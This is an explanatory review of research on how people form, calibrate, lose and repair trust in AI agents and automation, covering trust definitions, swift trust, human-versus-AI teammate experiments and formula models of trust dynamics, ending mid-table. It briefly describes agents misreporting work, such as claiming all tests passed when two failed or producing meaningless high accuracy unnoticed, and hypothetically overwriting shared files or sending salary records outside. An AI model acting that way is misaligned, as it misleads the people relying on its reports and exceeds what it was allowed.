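# How people form, lose and repair trust in AI agents they work with

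## What trust, reliance and reliability mean

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it take actions such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. It can work unsupervised for a long time, and the person who set the task then has to decide how much of the result to accept. Suppose an analyst asks an agent to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. The analyst does other work and comes back to a message that the job is done, with a tidy notebook of code and charts showing an accuracy above 90 per cent. The analyst could spend the rest of the morning going through it properly, or two minutes skimming the summary.

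In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) gave 20 professionals at a large technology company a coding agent and half an hour to do a task like this. The data did not record who had left, and the researchers said so in the written brief. When they tried the task beforehand with a single prompt, the agent built a substitute for the missing column from other columns, then used those same columns to predict it. The resulting high accuracy was meaningless. Of the 15 participants who ended with a trained model, 11 had a model with this flaw, and none of the 11 noticed it.

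### Advising and acting

In late 2026, agents write code, analyse data and put together presentations over many steps, while the person's role shifts towards framing the problem and verifying the results. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (V, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes software agents that change code, run tools, open requests to merge their changes and hand work to other agents. People also use AI for work they may have trouble judging. Ma and colleagues cite an analysis in which 16.8 per cent of workplace ChatGPT use fell outside the user's own occupation.

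Older decision aids mostly gave advice, such as a diagnosis or a route, which a person could accept or reject. V and colleagues use the example of a code patch to show what changes with an agent. A developer who reads a suggested patch before accepting it can catch a mistake. If an agent commits the same patch without review, a subtle fault may go unnoticed until the software fails in use, and the agent will also make its next such decision unsupervised.

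An agent can also do damage while producing a correct result. The analyst's notebook might be flawless, but the agent might have overwritten a shared file or sent salary records to an outside service while producing it, and reading the notebook wouldn't reveal that. Someone who works with an agent therefore has to judge both the product and the agent's conduct, and usually sees much more of the product.

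### Trust and its neighbours

Much of this research starts from a definition of trust from management studies. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as the "willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another ...". The truster expects the other party to do something that matters, and is willing to be vulnerable whether or not they can monitor or control that party. This definition excludes several things that look like trust. A farmer who plants a field takes a risk on rain but does not trust the weather, because the weather is not a party. An employee whose boss always punishes people for bringing bad news can predict the boss's reaction but will still withhold bad news. Two colleagues may cooperate without trust if a powerful manager would punish either of them for cheating, because cooperating then puts neither at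 much risk.

*On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025), a review of the subject, reports that philosophers treat being unable to monitor the other party as essential to trust. On that view, an analyst who reads every line of the notebook is not trusting the agent, regardless of how the analyst feels about it.

Trustworthiness is the qualities in the other party that give grounds for trust. The truster can only judge these qualities as they perceive them, and that perception can be wrong. Reliance is the act of accepting an agent's work, approving its actions or leaving it unchecked. Reliability is how often the agent does a given kind of task correctly. The definition must specify the kind of task because an agent may format tables almost without error and still mishandle missing data. Mayer and colleagues made the same point about people, arguing that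 the question "Do you trust them?" is incomplete unless it specifies what they are being trusted to do.

Lee and See distinguished trust from reliance more clearly in *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review that shaped most later work on trust in machines. They defined trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help a person reach a goal when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Beliefs about the machine shape this attitude, which influences the intention to use it, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Mayer and colleagues had earlier defined trust as willingness, one step later in this sequence, but they also separated it from the act. In their model, a person compares trust with the risk perceived in the situation and goes ahead if trust is greater. An analyst with the same level of trust can therefore send on a rough draft unread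 but check a board paper twice because it seems riskier.

Circumstances often lead people to rely on an agent without trusting it, or to trust it without relying on it. An analyst with a meeting in ten minutes may forward an agent's notebook that looks doubtful because there is no time to check it. Another may think the agent is capable but do the analysis by hand because explaining the job would take longer. Lee and See described a similar case, in which operators trusted an automatic system but had no time to engage it.

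Ma and colleagues observed both types among their participants. One designer had the lowest trust score of the 20 but still handed the implementation to the agent, lacking the skill to do it alone: "I feel uncomfortable asking AI to do it. But I need to." A data scientist with one of the highest scores explored the data first and steered the method by hand because the dataset was unfamiliar. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) report a similar pattern from interviews with eight graduate students. The students thought AI made mistakes but used it constantly because it was available at two in the morning and nobody would judge them for asking. They avoided their teaching assistants even though they trusted them. Eight interviews cannot show how common this is, and the students were describing their own habits, but these cases show that trust and reliance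 can move in opposite directions.

### Grounds for trusting a person or a machine

Mayer and colleagues reduced a long list of reasons for trusting someone to ability, benevolence and integrity. Lee and See proposed performance, purpose and process as the respective counterparts in automation.

| Ground for trusting a person | Counterpart in automation | What the analyst might ask |
|---|---|---|
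| Ability: skills and competence within a particular domain | Performance: what the system does, and how well it has done it so far | Has it built sound models from data like these? |
| Benevolence: wanting to do the truster good, apart from any profit motive | Purpose: why the designers built the system, and whether this use falls within their intent | Did its makers mean it for this sort of work? |
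| Integrity: adherence to principles that the truster finds acceptable | Process: how the system works, and whether its methods suit the situation | Where did the column it was predicting come from? |

A person can meet some of the grounds for trust but not others. Mayer and colleagues gave the example of an employee choosing a mentor. A senior manager who was highly skilled and known to be honest, but had no particular attachment to the employee, might use the employee's admission of a mistake in whatever way best served the company. A devoted mentor who did not understand the company could do real harm. Mayer and colleagues also define integrity as following principles the truster accepts, so a truster who rejects the pursuit of profit at all costs would not see integrity in someone who consistently follows that principle.

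People also differ in how readily they trust others in general, which Mayer and colleagues called propensity to trust. This propensity matters most before people know anything about the other party. At that stage, members of temporary teams often extend "swift trust" based only on each other's roles.

Lee and See changed the terms because automation "lacks intentionality". It has no loyalty to its user, though it embodies its designers' intentions. The two sets of terms match only loosely, especially "integrity" and "process". An agent may use methods that suit the task well but give a false account of what it did, and "process" does not obviously cover the false account.

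### Can a machine be benevolent or honest?

Several philosophers hold that the terms for trust between people do not apply to machines. *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) argues this from older accounts of trust. For Annette Baier, to trust people is to rely on their good will, not just on their dependable habits. For Russell Hardin, it requires believing that the other person's interests include one's own. Others tie trust to a judgement about what someone ought to do, whereas reliance needs only a prediction of what they will do. If a machine has no will, interests or obligations, people can rely on it but cannot trust it in any of these senses, however well it works. *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) illustrates the oddity of trusting a machine by asking what it would mean to feel betrayed by a car. McGrath, Duenser and colleagues (2024) object more narrowly in *Collaborative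 human-AI trust (CHAI-T)* that benevolence arguably cannot exist without intention, which they think technological systems have yet to attain. Mayer and colleagues' definition leaves a little more room for trust in machines, because it requires only that the truster perceive the other party as acting with volition.

The opposite case starts from the decisions machines now make. In *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (2025), Kox, Hennekens and colleagues pointed out that autonomous robots face trade-offs, such as choosing between a fast route and a safe one. A person harmed because a robot put speed first has a complaint about more than the robot's ability. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) gives an example from weapons targeting. A system may dependably find and hit enemy vehicles without ever taking into account whether civilians are nearby, and a perfect record of hits would not show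 whether it does. Kox and colleagues also had people carry out a simulated military mission with a human or robotic partner. Participants' ratings of the partner's benevolence and integrity did not simply follow their ratings of its ability, and the pattern was the same for both kinds of partner.

A third position applies moral terms to the people behind an AI system rather than to the AI itself. *Beyond Abstract Compliance* (2026) argues that trust in AI is possible only if the people who design, deploy and govern it act with integrity. Kox and colleagues accept much of this view, since they regard the values reflected in a robot's choices as those of its developers.

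The two camps are partly answering different questions. The experiment shows that people judge a robot's intentions when asked to, but it does not show that the robot has any. For work with agents, integrity seems less open to the objection than benevolence. Mayer and colleagues listed the match between a party's words and actions as one of the things that affect judgements of integrity. If an agent reports that all tests passed when two failed, a colleague can establish the mismatch without any theory of machine intention. Good will towards the user is much harder to tie to anything observable, so the designers' purpose is probably a more usable idea than benevolence.

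### Matching trust to reliability

Calibration is the match between a person's trust or reliance and the agent's reliability. Lee and See used "overtrust" for trust that exceeds what the system can do, and "distrust" for trust that falls short of it. Their example of overtrust was the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who let a faulty automated navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Their example of distrust was some paper mill operators who rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit.

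Over-reliance and under-reliance describe single decisions. A person over-relies by accepting an agent's work when it is wrong, and under-relies by rejecting it when it is right. Someone whose trust is well calibrated on average can still do both. If an agent gets nine notebooks in ten right, an analyst who knows that rate and accepts all ten will over-rely once. If the analyst instead rejects one at random, it will probably be a good one, which is under-reliance. To do better, the analyst has to tell the bad notebook from the others. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) found that researchers have turned these ideas into several formulas and do not agree on which to use.

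Well-calibrated trust does not guarantee good results. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) cites conflicting experiments on whether it improves them and gives one reason it might not: if a person and a machine tend to fail on the same cases, it makes little difference which one the person relies on. A person may also reasonably rely on a system that does a task worse than they would, if that frees them for something more important.

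### How researchers measure trust

Researchers can measure trust directly by asking people about it. Ma and colleagues built their trust score from four questionnaire items, on trust in AI for data-science tasks, trust in it without human oversight, and comfort with delegating ordinary and high-stakes work. Other researchers record how often people accept a suggestion, change their own answer after seeing it, or check it. Mayer and colleagues wanted both, a survey to measure willingness to take a risk and observation to measure the risk actually taken, with monitoring scored in reverse so that more checking counts as less risk. The National Academies noted that many studies skip the survey and treat reliance as trust. They also saw merit in measuring distrust on its own scale, because a person can have little trust in a system without actively distrusting it.

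Even a careful questionnaire can disagree with behaviour, because its questions are usually about AI in general or a whole class of tasks, while behaviour depends on the deadline, the stakes and the person's own skill that day. People also misjudge what they will do. Ma and colleagues asked participants to rate how involved they stay when they work with an agent, on a scale of one to five, and then scored their sessions on the same scale. The 12 novices claimed about one point more involvement than they showed, and none claimed less than they showed. One designer who described a human-led way of working sent only two prompts in the session, and the first was mostly pasted from the task brief. Some of this gap may come from the unfamiliar task, since participants had been rating their usual work. Trust scores rose with confidence in the output (a rank correlation of 0.68, where 1 is a perfect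 match) but had no clear relation to its quality. The study covered only 20 people from a single firm, so these findings need testing in larger studies.

Behaviour is also an imperfect measure of trust. Someone may accept a recommendation because it matches what they already thought, and *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes that agreement with an AI's conclusion can reduce scrutiny of its reasoning. Time spent checking can mislead too. The designer with the lowest trust score in the study by Ma and colleagues kept reading the agent's output, so her reading time would suggest careful checking, but she admitted that she did not understand the output and could not "really pick out issues".

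Most of the behavioural measures also come from experiments with AI advisers. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants gave their own answer first, then saw the AI's and could revise theirs, so researchers could see what the advice had changed. When an analyst returns to a notebook that an agent has completed, there is no first answer to compare with the result. Researchers can instead record which actions the analyst approved, which files the analyst opened, and whether anyone reran the code.

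## How trust starts before there is a track record

People often have to decide how far to trust an AI agent before they have seen it do any work. They have long faced the same problem with each other. A film crew gathers for one production, then disbands. In *Teaming on the Fly*, Edmondson describes emergency room clinicians who come together to treat one patient, then move on to other cases with different colleagues. Members of such groups have no time to learn from experience who is competent or honest, but they can't start work without relying on each other.

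### Swift trust in temporary teams

In *Swift Trust and Temporary Groups*, Meyerson, Weick and colleagues (1996) argued that members of these groups rely mostly on expectations they bring with them, in place of experience with one another. They called the result "swift trust". The most important expectations come from roles. Someone who has worked with other camera operators knows roughly what a new one will do, without knowing anything about the person. Broader categories, such as an occupation or an industry, work in a similar way. Reputation matters too, especially in a trade with few workers, where people expect to meet again and a bad name loses them jobs. The chapter also briefly considers the contractor who puts the group together. The contractor has presumably judged each person hired to be fit for the job, and the rest of the crew can rely on that judgement.

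Members of temporary groups also tend to act as though they already trust each other. This can create real trust, because people who see others take the risk of trusting are more willing to take it themselves.

Bechky's study of film sets, *Gaffers, gofers, and grips* (2006), supports the emphasis on roles. A structured system of roles organises the work on each set and carries over to the next, even though film projects look unstable. Crew members work out the details on the spot, and they show each other what a role requires partly by giving enthusiastic thanks.

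The theory also predicts what will damage swift trust. If people behave inconsistently or their roles blur together, they become harder to predict, and others trusted them because they were predictable. A first failure also does more damage when people have no good experience to weigh against it. A missed cue on the first morning may be all that anyone knows about a person, whereas after ten productions together it is one lapse among many successes.

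Jarvenpaa and Leidner looked for swift trust in a harder setting in *Communication and Trust in Global Virtual Teams* (1999), a series of case studies of teams whose members lived far apart, came from different cultures and could work on their shared project only through computers. They concluded that such teams may develop a form of swift trust, but that it is "very fragile and temporal". Distance probably makes it more fragile, since a person who gets no reply cannot tell whether the colleague is ill, offline or idle. In *Is Anybody Out There?* (1998), an earlier eight-week study of 75 international teams, Jarvenpaa, Knoll and Leidner found that two weeks of trust-building exercises had a significant effect on members, so people can influence trust at this stage.

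Researchers had long identified different sources of swift trust without comparing them. In *How to create trust quickly*, Kroeger, Racko and Burchell (2021) tested seven at once. They asked 172 project managers to recall their last completed project and rate how far, early on, they had trusted their teammates' ability, benevolence and integrity. Only clear roles and an expectation of working with the same people again predicted all three. Clear roles were most strongly linked to trust in ability (a standardised coefficient of 0.50, where 0 means no link), while expected future work was most strongly linked to trust in benevolence (0.43). A good reputation predicted only trust in ability, and only weakly (0.16).

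Certificates and membership of professional bodies predicted none of the three. A general readiness to trust people didn't either, once the analysis took other factors into account, although Mayer and colleagues had expected this to matter most at the start. The managers were recalling finished projects, and a good outcome may have made them remember both the roles and the early trust as better than they were. The survey is still the best guide here to which cues matter most between people.

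### Which cues an AI agent supplies

The easiest cue to give an AI agent is a job title. If roles matter as much as the project managers' answers suggest, introducing an agent as a data analyst may greatly increase trust in it. But a person's title usually reflects years of training, while an agent can switch from data analyst to copywriter with only a change of instructions, so its title is weaker evidence of what it can do. Kroeger and colleagues review work suggesting that people want to see a little skill as well as a title, and that teams should give new members meaningful tasks early on. This is easy with an agent, which can do a trial task in minutes, though the trial shows only how well it does that kind of task.

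A new agent has no professional reputation of its own, but its maker does. In *Swift Trust in Mobile Ad Hoc Human-Robot Teams*, Milivojevic, Yusuf and colleagues (2024) interviewed people who had just worked with two unfamiliar robots. One said they naturally trusted the people who built such things and assumed that a lot of thought had gone into making them. A maker's reputation is a reasonable clue to general quality, but it gives little information about how an agent will handle one company's untidy personnel records.

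An employer who endorses an agent plays the same role as the contractor in a film crew. Another participant in the robot study reasoned that the university would not have brought in a machine that it expected to fail: "You must have had faith in that machine." This reasoning is sound if whoever introduces the machine has tested it on the job it will do. But an employer may have bought an agent because it was cheap or because competitors had one, and staff usually can't tell why it was chosen.

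Fluent language is a less reliable cue. A person who writes clearly about a statistical method has usually learned something about it, so fluency is a fair first sign of ability. An AI agent can write just as clearly about a wrong analysis, so its fluency is a much weaker sign. Many participants in Ma and colleagues' study, for example, ended up with tidy but worthless models.

Any agent can be given a human name, whether or not it is reliable. The name might make the agent seem more like a colleague, but evidence on this is thin. Georganta and Ulfert (2024), in *My colleague is an AI! Trust differences between AI and human teammates*, gave a human newcomer and an AI newcomer the same name, Dawn, and almost the same written profile, so their experiment cannot show what effect the name or the profile had.

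An agent has nothing of its own to lose. A camera operator who lets a crew down may find no work on the next production, but an agent has no career, and a user who expects to work with it again gives it no reason to take more care. Its maker could lose customers, but may never hear about one bad notebook. Among the project managers, the prospect of working together again was the best predictor of trust in benevolence, and benevolence is also the ground for trust that is hardest to apply to a machine. Acting as if trust already existed may also help less with an agent. A human colleague may try to live up to the trust that others show, but there is no obvious reason to expect this of an agent.

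### New human and AI teammates compared

The experiment with Dawn put these cues into a short story. Georganta and Ulfert asked 127 people, most of them students, to imagine being the marketing expert on a publisher's five-person team planning a new author's book tour. The team was doing well when its data analyst moved to another project and Dawn took over. Dawn was an AI for 59 participants and a person for the other 68. In both versions, Dawn's profile listed strengths, an award for data analysis, and praise from previous colleagues.

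Participants then answered questions about cognitive trust, which is confidence in someone's competence and reliability, and affective trust, which is faith in their good intentions and depends more on care and emotional ties. They had almost the same cognitive trust in the AI and the human Dawn, but less affective trust in the AI. They also rated the AI less trustworthy overall, giving it 3.75 on a scale of one to five, compared with 4.02 for the human.

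Participants chose how the team should handle two situations, and their choices did not differ between the two versions. But these choices were a weak test of reliance on Dawn. One situation was about how the team should divide its tasks, and a collective decision counted as showing more trust than leaving it to a supervisor. Participants' trust in Dawn was almost unrelated to their choices.

In two other experiments, reported in *Would you trust an AI team member?* (Georganta and Ulfert, 2024), participants actually worked together, in 247 teams of two and 106 teams of three. Each team designed a fitness app for students and for people over 65, in either order. Each member held information that the others needed. They communicated only by text, and each message showed the sender's role but no name. In some teams, the software developer was presented as an AI but played by a human participant,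 because AI systems could not yet hold a natural enough conversation. Developers in both kinds of team had the same training in how to write, which included sticking to facts and avoiding emotion.

The table gives the average trust in the newcomer or software developer in all three experiments, on a scale of one to five.

| Experiment | Cognitive trust: AI | Cognitive trust: human | Affective trust: AI | Affective trust: human |
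|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined team, 127 people | 4.24 | 4.28 | 3.58 | 4.02 |
| Real pairs, 247 teams | 3.95 | 4.25 | 3.40 | 3.51 |
| Real teams of three, 106 teams | 3.93 | 3.95 | 3.21 | 3.44 |

Only the gaps in affective trust in the imagined team and cognitive trust in the pairs were statistically significant. In the teams of three, the supposed AI made no significant difference to trust in the developer or in the team as a whole. Teams with an AI did the task as well as all-human teams, both in pairs and in threes.

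A much larger body of evidence points to small differences on average. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) reviews 162 studies in which people dealt one to one with either a human or an artificial agent that performed equally well. The agents included chatbots, virtual humans and robots, and people secretly operated some of them. The review pools 146 of the studies and expresses each difference in standard deviations, where 0.2 counts as small and 0.5 as medium.

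In the 18 studies that measured trust by what people did, such as taking a risk on the partner, the difference was close to zero (0.02 lower for agents). In the 25 studies that asked people how much they trusted the partner, agents scored 0.11 lower. That gap was not statistically significant, but the data were too weak to rule out a small real difference. People did rate agents as clearly less competent (0.46 lower) and less likeable (0.35 lower), and held them less responsible for what happened (0.51 lower). These figures come from different sets of studies, so they do not show that the same people rated an agent as less competent and trusted it equally.

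### Why the results differ

This may be partly because imagining a teammate differs from dealing with one. A written profile can establish that an AI is good at data analysis, but it gives readers little reason to think the AI would care about their difficulties. They can more easily assume that a human would. In the text chats, both kinds of partner wrote in the same unemotional style, so the human had less chance to show warmth and the gap in affective trust was smaller. Zhou and colleagues found a similar pattern for qualities such as rapport and empathy, which are close to affective trust but not the same. Agents scored much lower than humans when people only imagined the encounter (0.71), but there was no significant difference when they interacted in real time.

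The contrast between pairs and teams of three is harder to explain. Georganta and Ulfert suggest that in a pair, the difference between human and AI splits the team in half, so the human finds it hard to see the pair as one group. A second human may weaken that division. People paired with an AI did identify less with their team, which fits this explanation.

The participants who played the AI also trusted their partners less than the developers in all-human pairs did (3.57 against 3.85), although these partners were openly human. Some of the lost trust therefore seems to come from being in a mixed pair, or from the role-play itself, rather than from doubts about what an AI can do. In Georganta and Ulfert's model, the lower trust comes from seeing the AI as less trustworthy, but in the data for the pairs, the simple correlation between the type of partner and perceived trustworthiness was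 almost zero (0.01).

The finding of no difference in teams of three also needs some caution, because there were fewer than half as many of these teams as pairs and a modest gap could easily have been missed. The gap in affective trust was larger than in the pairs, though the gap in cognitive trust had almost disappeared.

Results also vary widely. In the studies that asked people about their trust, Zhou and colleagues attributed about three-quarters of the variation to real differences between studies and the rest to chance. An average near zero can therefore include settings where people trust agents less and others where they trust them more. Appearance seems to affect first impressions of skill. Agents that looked different from the human partner scored 0.61 lower on competence, while those that looked the same scored 0.17 lower, which was not a significant difference.

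Most of this research used systems much simpler than the agents of late 2026, or people pretending to be systems. It also compared partners that performed equally well, so equal trust was appropriate. A real agent may be much better or worse than the colleague whose work it takes over. People can tell little about which it is from the cues available on the first day, so they could trust it as much as they would a new colleague and still trust it far too much or too little.

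### The expectation that machines do not err

Some researchers have proposed that people start with more trust in machines than in other people because they expect machines to work without mistakes. They call this the "perfect automation schema", a schema being an existing set of beliefs that people apply to a new case. The expectation comes from everyday experience with machines such as pocket calculators, which give the right answer every time. People who expected the same of an AI agent would trust it a great deal at first, but might react strongly to its first error because they would see it as a sign that the agent was broken, as one wrong sum would be for a calculator.

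Georganta and Ulfert suggest that people in pairs may have had lower cognitive trust in AI partners because they expected more from an AI than from a human and felt let down when they worked with it. They did not test this explanation. They also cite research in which people sometimes trusted AI more than humans when it had special expertise, but preferred humans for tasks that seemed to need human skills.

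Other results fit poorly with the idea that people expect machines to be close to perfect. If they did, they should have started with more cognitive trust in the AI version of Dawn than in the human version, but they did not. In the studies that Zhou and colleagues pooled, people rated agents as less competent than humans who performed equally well, which is the opposite of what the schema predicts. In the study by Milivojevic and colleagues, people who worked with robots disagreed. One admired robots for easily doing what people cannot, while another expected "a slip up somewhere".

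Whether people expect a machine to be perfect probably depends on the kind of machine and on the person. Someone who thinks of an AI agent as a powerful calculator has reason to expect exact results, and someone who has caught a chatbot inventing a reference does not. An average of their expectations would show little, even if both held strong views. The evidence doesn't support assuming that people normally start working with agents expecting them to be perfect.

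### One person and two robots

Milivojevic and colleagues observed what happens when robots stop responding to people who have just met them. Over four days in December 2023, they recruited 20 members of the public at a former department store in Bristol, along with a police officer and a firefighter. Fifteen of the 22 had no experience with robots, and the rest had little. Each participant played a firefighter checking a building for gas leaks after a fire, with help from two small wheeled robots. Participants believed the robots were acting on their own, but two experimenters were secretly driving them.

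The participant walked around a space of about 200 square metres with a tablet, looking for ten codes that stood for gas pipes. Five pipes were safe, and scanning each one earned one point. The other five were damaged. For each damaged pipe, the participant had to call a robot and wait ten seconds while it scanned a second code near the floor, which earned five points. When not called, the robots travelled around the edge of the room making their own inspections.

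Everything worked for half of the participants, but for the other half the robots stopped answering after three minutes. The tablet warned of a possible communications problem, and anyone who called a robot saw the message "Robot is unavailable" while the robot continued along its route. Three minutes later, the tablet announced that communications were back, and the robots responded again.

People formed first impressions of the two robots quickly, from slight cues that had nothing to do with whether a robot would answer when called. One participant dismissed the robots as "just some toys", while another thought they looked like well-made Mars rovers. Some were sure that one robot was faster, although both had identical hardware. People did more joint scans with the blue robot, mainly because it had set off in the same direction as they had and was usually closer.

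Participants filled in a trust questionnaire before and after the task. Those who experienced the interruption ended with significantly less trust in the robots than those who did not, and their ratings of the robots' integrity and teamwork also worsened relative to the other group's. They sent each robot about 18 messages, while the other group sent the blue robot about seven and the red one about five. They also scanned more codes alone (6.4 on average, against 5.3) and took longer to finish (8 minutes 28 seconds, against 6 minutes 15 seconds), though they may have spent some of the extra time waiting for the robots to respond.

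The number of joint scans did not differ significantly between the two groups. Milivojevic and colleagues think participants were committed enough to the task to go back to the damaged pipes once the robots were working. Their trust had fallen, but they kept relying on the robots, probably because they had no other way to earn those points.

People interpreted the silence very differently. Some thought the robots were probably "doing something more important", while others called them rude or selfish. One participant at first assumed there was a signal fault or the robot was too busy to answer, and began to suspect "an integrity issue" only after this had happened three or four times. The message on the tablet gave no reason for the refusal, so participants had to supply their own. Users are in much the same position when an AI agent stops responding halfway through a task without explanation.

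Trust recovered only partly at best. Some participants said the robots' return to work had not restored their trust, although a majority thought a proper explanation could repair it. Because the second questionnaire came only at the end, the interviews are the only evidence of any recovery, and they come from a small group. One participant was willing to go back to "like half trust" after learning that a robot could suddenly cut out for a long time. That seems reasonable, since the participant had started with almost no evidence about the robots and now knew of a real weakness.

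## How trust moves with each success and failure

After a few weeks with an AI agent, people can judge it by how some of its work turned out, rather than by its maker's name or its fluent prose. Most studies measure trust in a machine only once, at the end of an experiment, so they don't show how that trust developed. In a smaller group of studies, people rate their trust after every task, which shows how much each success or failure changes it.

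### Failures move trust further than successes

*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) describes an early study of this kind, which Lee and Moray ran in 1992. Participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant for 60 trials over three days, and could control its pumps and heater by hand or leave them on automatic. Their trust rose slowly while a pump worked, then fell sharply on the two trials when it malfunctioned.

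There were so few failures that it was unclear whether people would react as strongly once they were used to them. Yang and colleagues used an aid that failed much more often, giving the right answer 70, 80 or 90 per cent of the time. They showed 75 people 150 pictures, then gave them 40 memory tests, each pairing a picture they had seen with a new one. Participants chose a picture, saw which one the aid recommended, chose again and learned whether their final answer was right. Because there were only two pictures, they could always work out whether the aid had been right too. They then rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100.

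| Person's first answer | Aid's advice | Person's final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

When a person was right both before and after the advice, their trust in the aid fell 3.7 points after bad advice and rose 1.2 after good advice. When a person was wrong both times, trust fell 4.2 points after bad advice and rose 1.6 after good advice. A failure therefore changed trust roughly three times as much as a success. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey studied an aid for diagnosing faults and also found that failures affected trust more than correct recommendations did. Failures also had the stronger effect on complacency, the tendency to stop checking.

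How much trust people lost also depended on the final result. Trust fell by 3.7 points when people ignored bad advice and got the answer right, and by 5.0 points when they gave up a correct answer to follow it. If the same holds at work, an agent will lose less trust when a colleague catches its mistake than when the mistake reaches a client, even though the agent is equally unreliable in both cases.

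Errors on easy tasks seem to do particular harm. In experiments with aids for detecting targets, people trusted an aid less after it missed targets they could easily spot themselves. The memory tests give weaker support. When the aid and the final answer were both wrong, trust fell by 5.0 points if the person's first answer had been right and by 4.2 if it had been wrong, a difference that was not quite statistically significant. *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines* (2022) proposes that people react differently to typical human mistakes and to mistakes that few people would make. For example, an AI agent may build a sound statistical model and then miscount the rows in a table. A user who takes the miscount as a sign of poor statistical skill will wrongly conclude that the model is unsound.

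### Trust as a running count

In *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, Guo and Yang (2020) turned these patterns into a formula. It keeps two running totals, a for good experience and b for bad, and calculates trust from them:

trust = a / (a + b)

Each success adds ws to a, and each failure adds wf to b. The starting values of a and b stand for what a person believes before seeing any work. Someone with a = 80 and b = 20 starts with the same trust as someone with a = 8 and b = 2, but needs much more evidence to change their mind. Researchers call this a Beta model because the formula gives the average of a Beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a number between 0 and 1.

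In this invented example, a user starts with a = 8 and b = 2, and a failure counts three times as much as a success (ws = 1, wf = 3).

| Stage | a | b | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any work | 8 | 2 | 0.80 |
| After nine successes | 17 | 2 | 0.89 |
| After one failure | 17 | 5 | 0.77 |
| After 26 more successes | 43 | 5 | 0.90 |

After nine successes, one failure lowers trust below its starting level of 0.80. It would then take three more successes to return to 0.80 and 26 to return to the level just before the failure.

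Failures can affect trust more than successes even when people treat machines fairly. If the same user gave both equal weight (ws = wf = 1) and started with trust at 0.80, a success would raise it by about 0.02 and a failure would lower it by about 0.07, because a user who expects success is more surprised by failure. The threefold difference in the memory tests therefore doesn't prove that people overreacted.

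The model's weights are better evidence of overreaction. Guo and Yang fitted their model to data from 39 people who flew four simulated drones while checking the drones' pictures for threats. Over 100 trials, the weight on failures was generally larger than the weight on successes. The memory tests are consistent with this. After 40 tests, average trust was 57, 74 and 82 for aids that were right 70, 80 and 90 per cent of the time. Each trust rating was below the aid's reliability, though a rating of 74 may not mean that a person expects the aid to be right 74 per cent of the time.

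The model predicted people's ratings with a typical error of 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, and did better than two earlier models. But it did not fit everyone's ratings. Some participants' trust rose and fell throughout, and four reported very little trust almost all the time, whatever the drones did.

### Early failures and late ones

In the Beta model, each event matters less as experience grows. If the agent in the example failed on its first task, trust would drop from 0.80 to 0.62. After nine successes, a failure lowers trust by 0.12, and after 100 successes by only 0.03. Guo and Yang saw this pattern in most of their participants, whose ratings changed a lot at first and then settled.

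In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018), people watched a robot clear a table and could step in, for example when it reached for a wine glass. The more they trusted the robot, the more trust they lost when it failed. The formula fits both this finding and the earlier one, though they seem to conflict. When two people have equal experience, the one with more trust loses more after a failure, but each person's trust becomes steadier as they gain experience.

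An early failure does more damage at the time than a late one, but in the model its final effect is the same. One failure followed by nine successes gives 0.77, and so do nine successes followed by one failure. For real people, the order may matter. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reviews some research in which first impressions had a lasting influence and other research in which people gave most weight to the latest result, so it is unclear whether early or late results matter more.

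An early failure can also do lasting harm. If an agent botches its first job, an analyst may go back to working by hand and so never see the successes that would have restored trust. The participants in Milivojevic and colleagues' gas-leak exercise could not stop using the robots, because they needed them to earn points.

Once people have formed a view, they may be too slow to change it. Biswas and colleagues had 240 people use a simulated AI assistant to check grammar, plan a day's travel and answer questions about pictures. In each of ten rounds per task, participants either answered themselves or let the assistant answer, then saw the correct answer and estimated the assistant's chance of being right next time.

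Before each task, the researchers also asked what participants would think after one correct answer and after one wrong one. The replies showed how firmly each person held their belief, so the researchers could work out how far it should move under Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability on new evidence. Participants' beliefs moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as they should have. This is an average over successes and failures, so participants could still have given failures more weight.

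### Failures that go unnoticed

Guo and Yang's formula assumes that people learn at once whether a machine has succeeded. In the memory tests and in the study by Biswas and colleagues, participants saw the right answer every time. At work, a flawed notebook can look just like a sound one, as it did to 11 of the professionals in Ma and colleagues' study. If a user mistakes a failure for a success, the model would add to a when it should add to b.

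Suppose the agent in the invented example is right 90 per cent of the time. Over many tasks, the starting values of a and b stop mattering, and trust settles at a level that depends only on the agent's reliability and the two weights. In every 100 tasks, the 90 successes add 90 to a, and the ten failures add 30 to b if the user notices them all. Trust then settles at 90 / (90 + 30), or 0.75, so even a user who catches every failure ends up trusting the agent too little.

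Now suppose the user notices only a share d of the failures and counts the rest as successes. In every 100 tasks, 10d failures add 30d to b, and the other 100 − 10d tasks each add 1 to a:

long-run trust = (100 − 10d) / (100 − 10d + 30d) = (100 − 10d) / (100 + 20d)

Setting this equal to the agent's true reliability of 0.90 gives 100 − 10d = 90 + 18d, so d = 10/28, or about 36 per cent. A user who notices more than 36 per cent of the failures will trust the agent too little, and one who notices fewer will trust it too much.

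| Share of failures noticed | Long-run trust in an agent that is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.75 |
| 50% | 0.86 |
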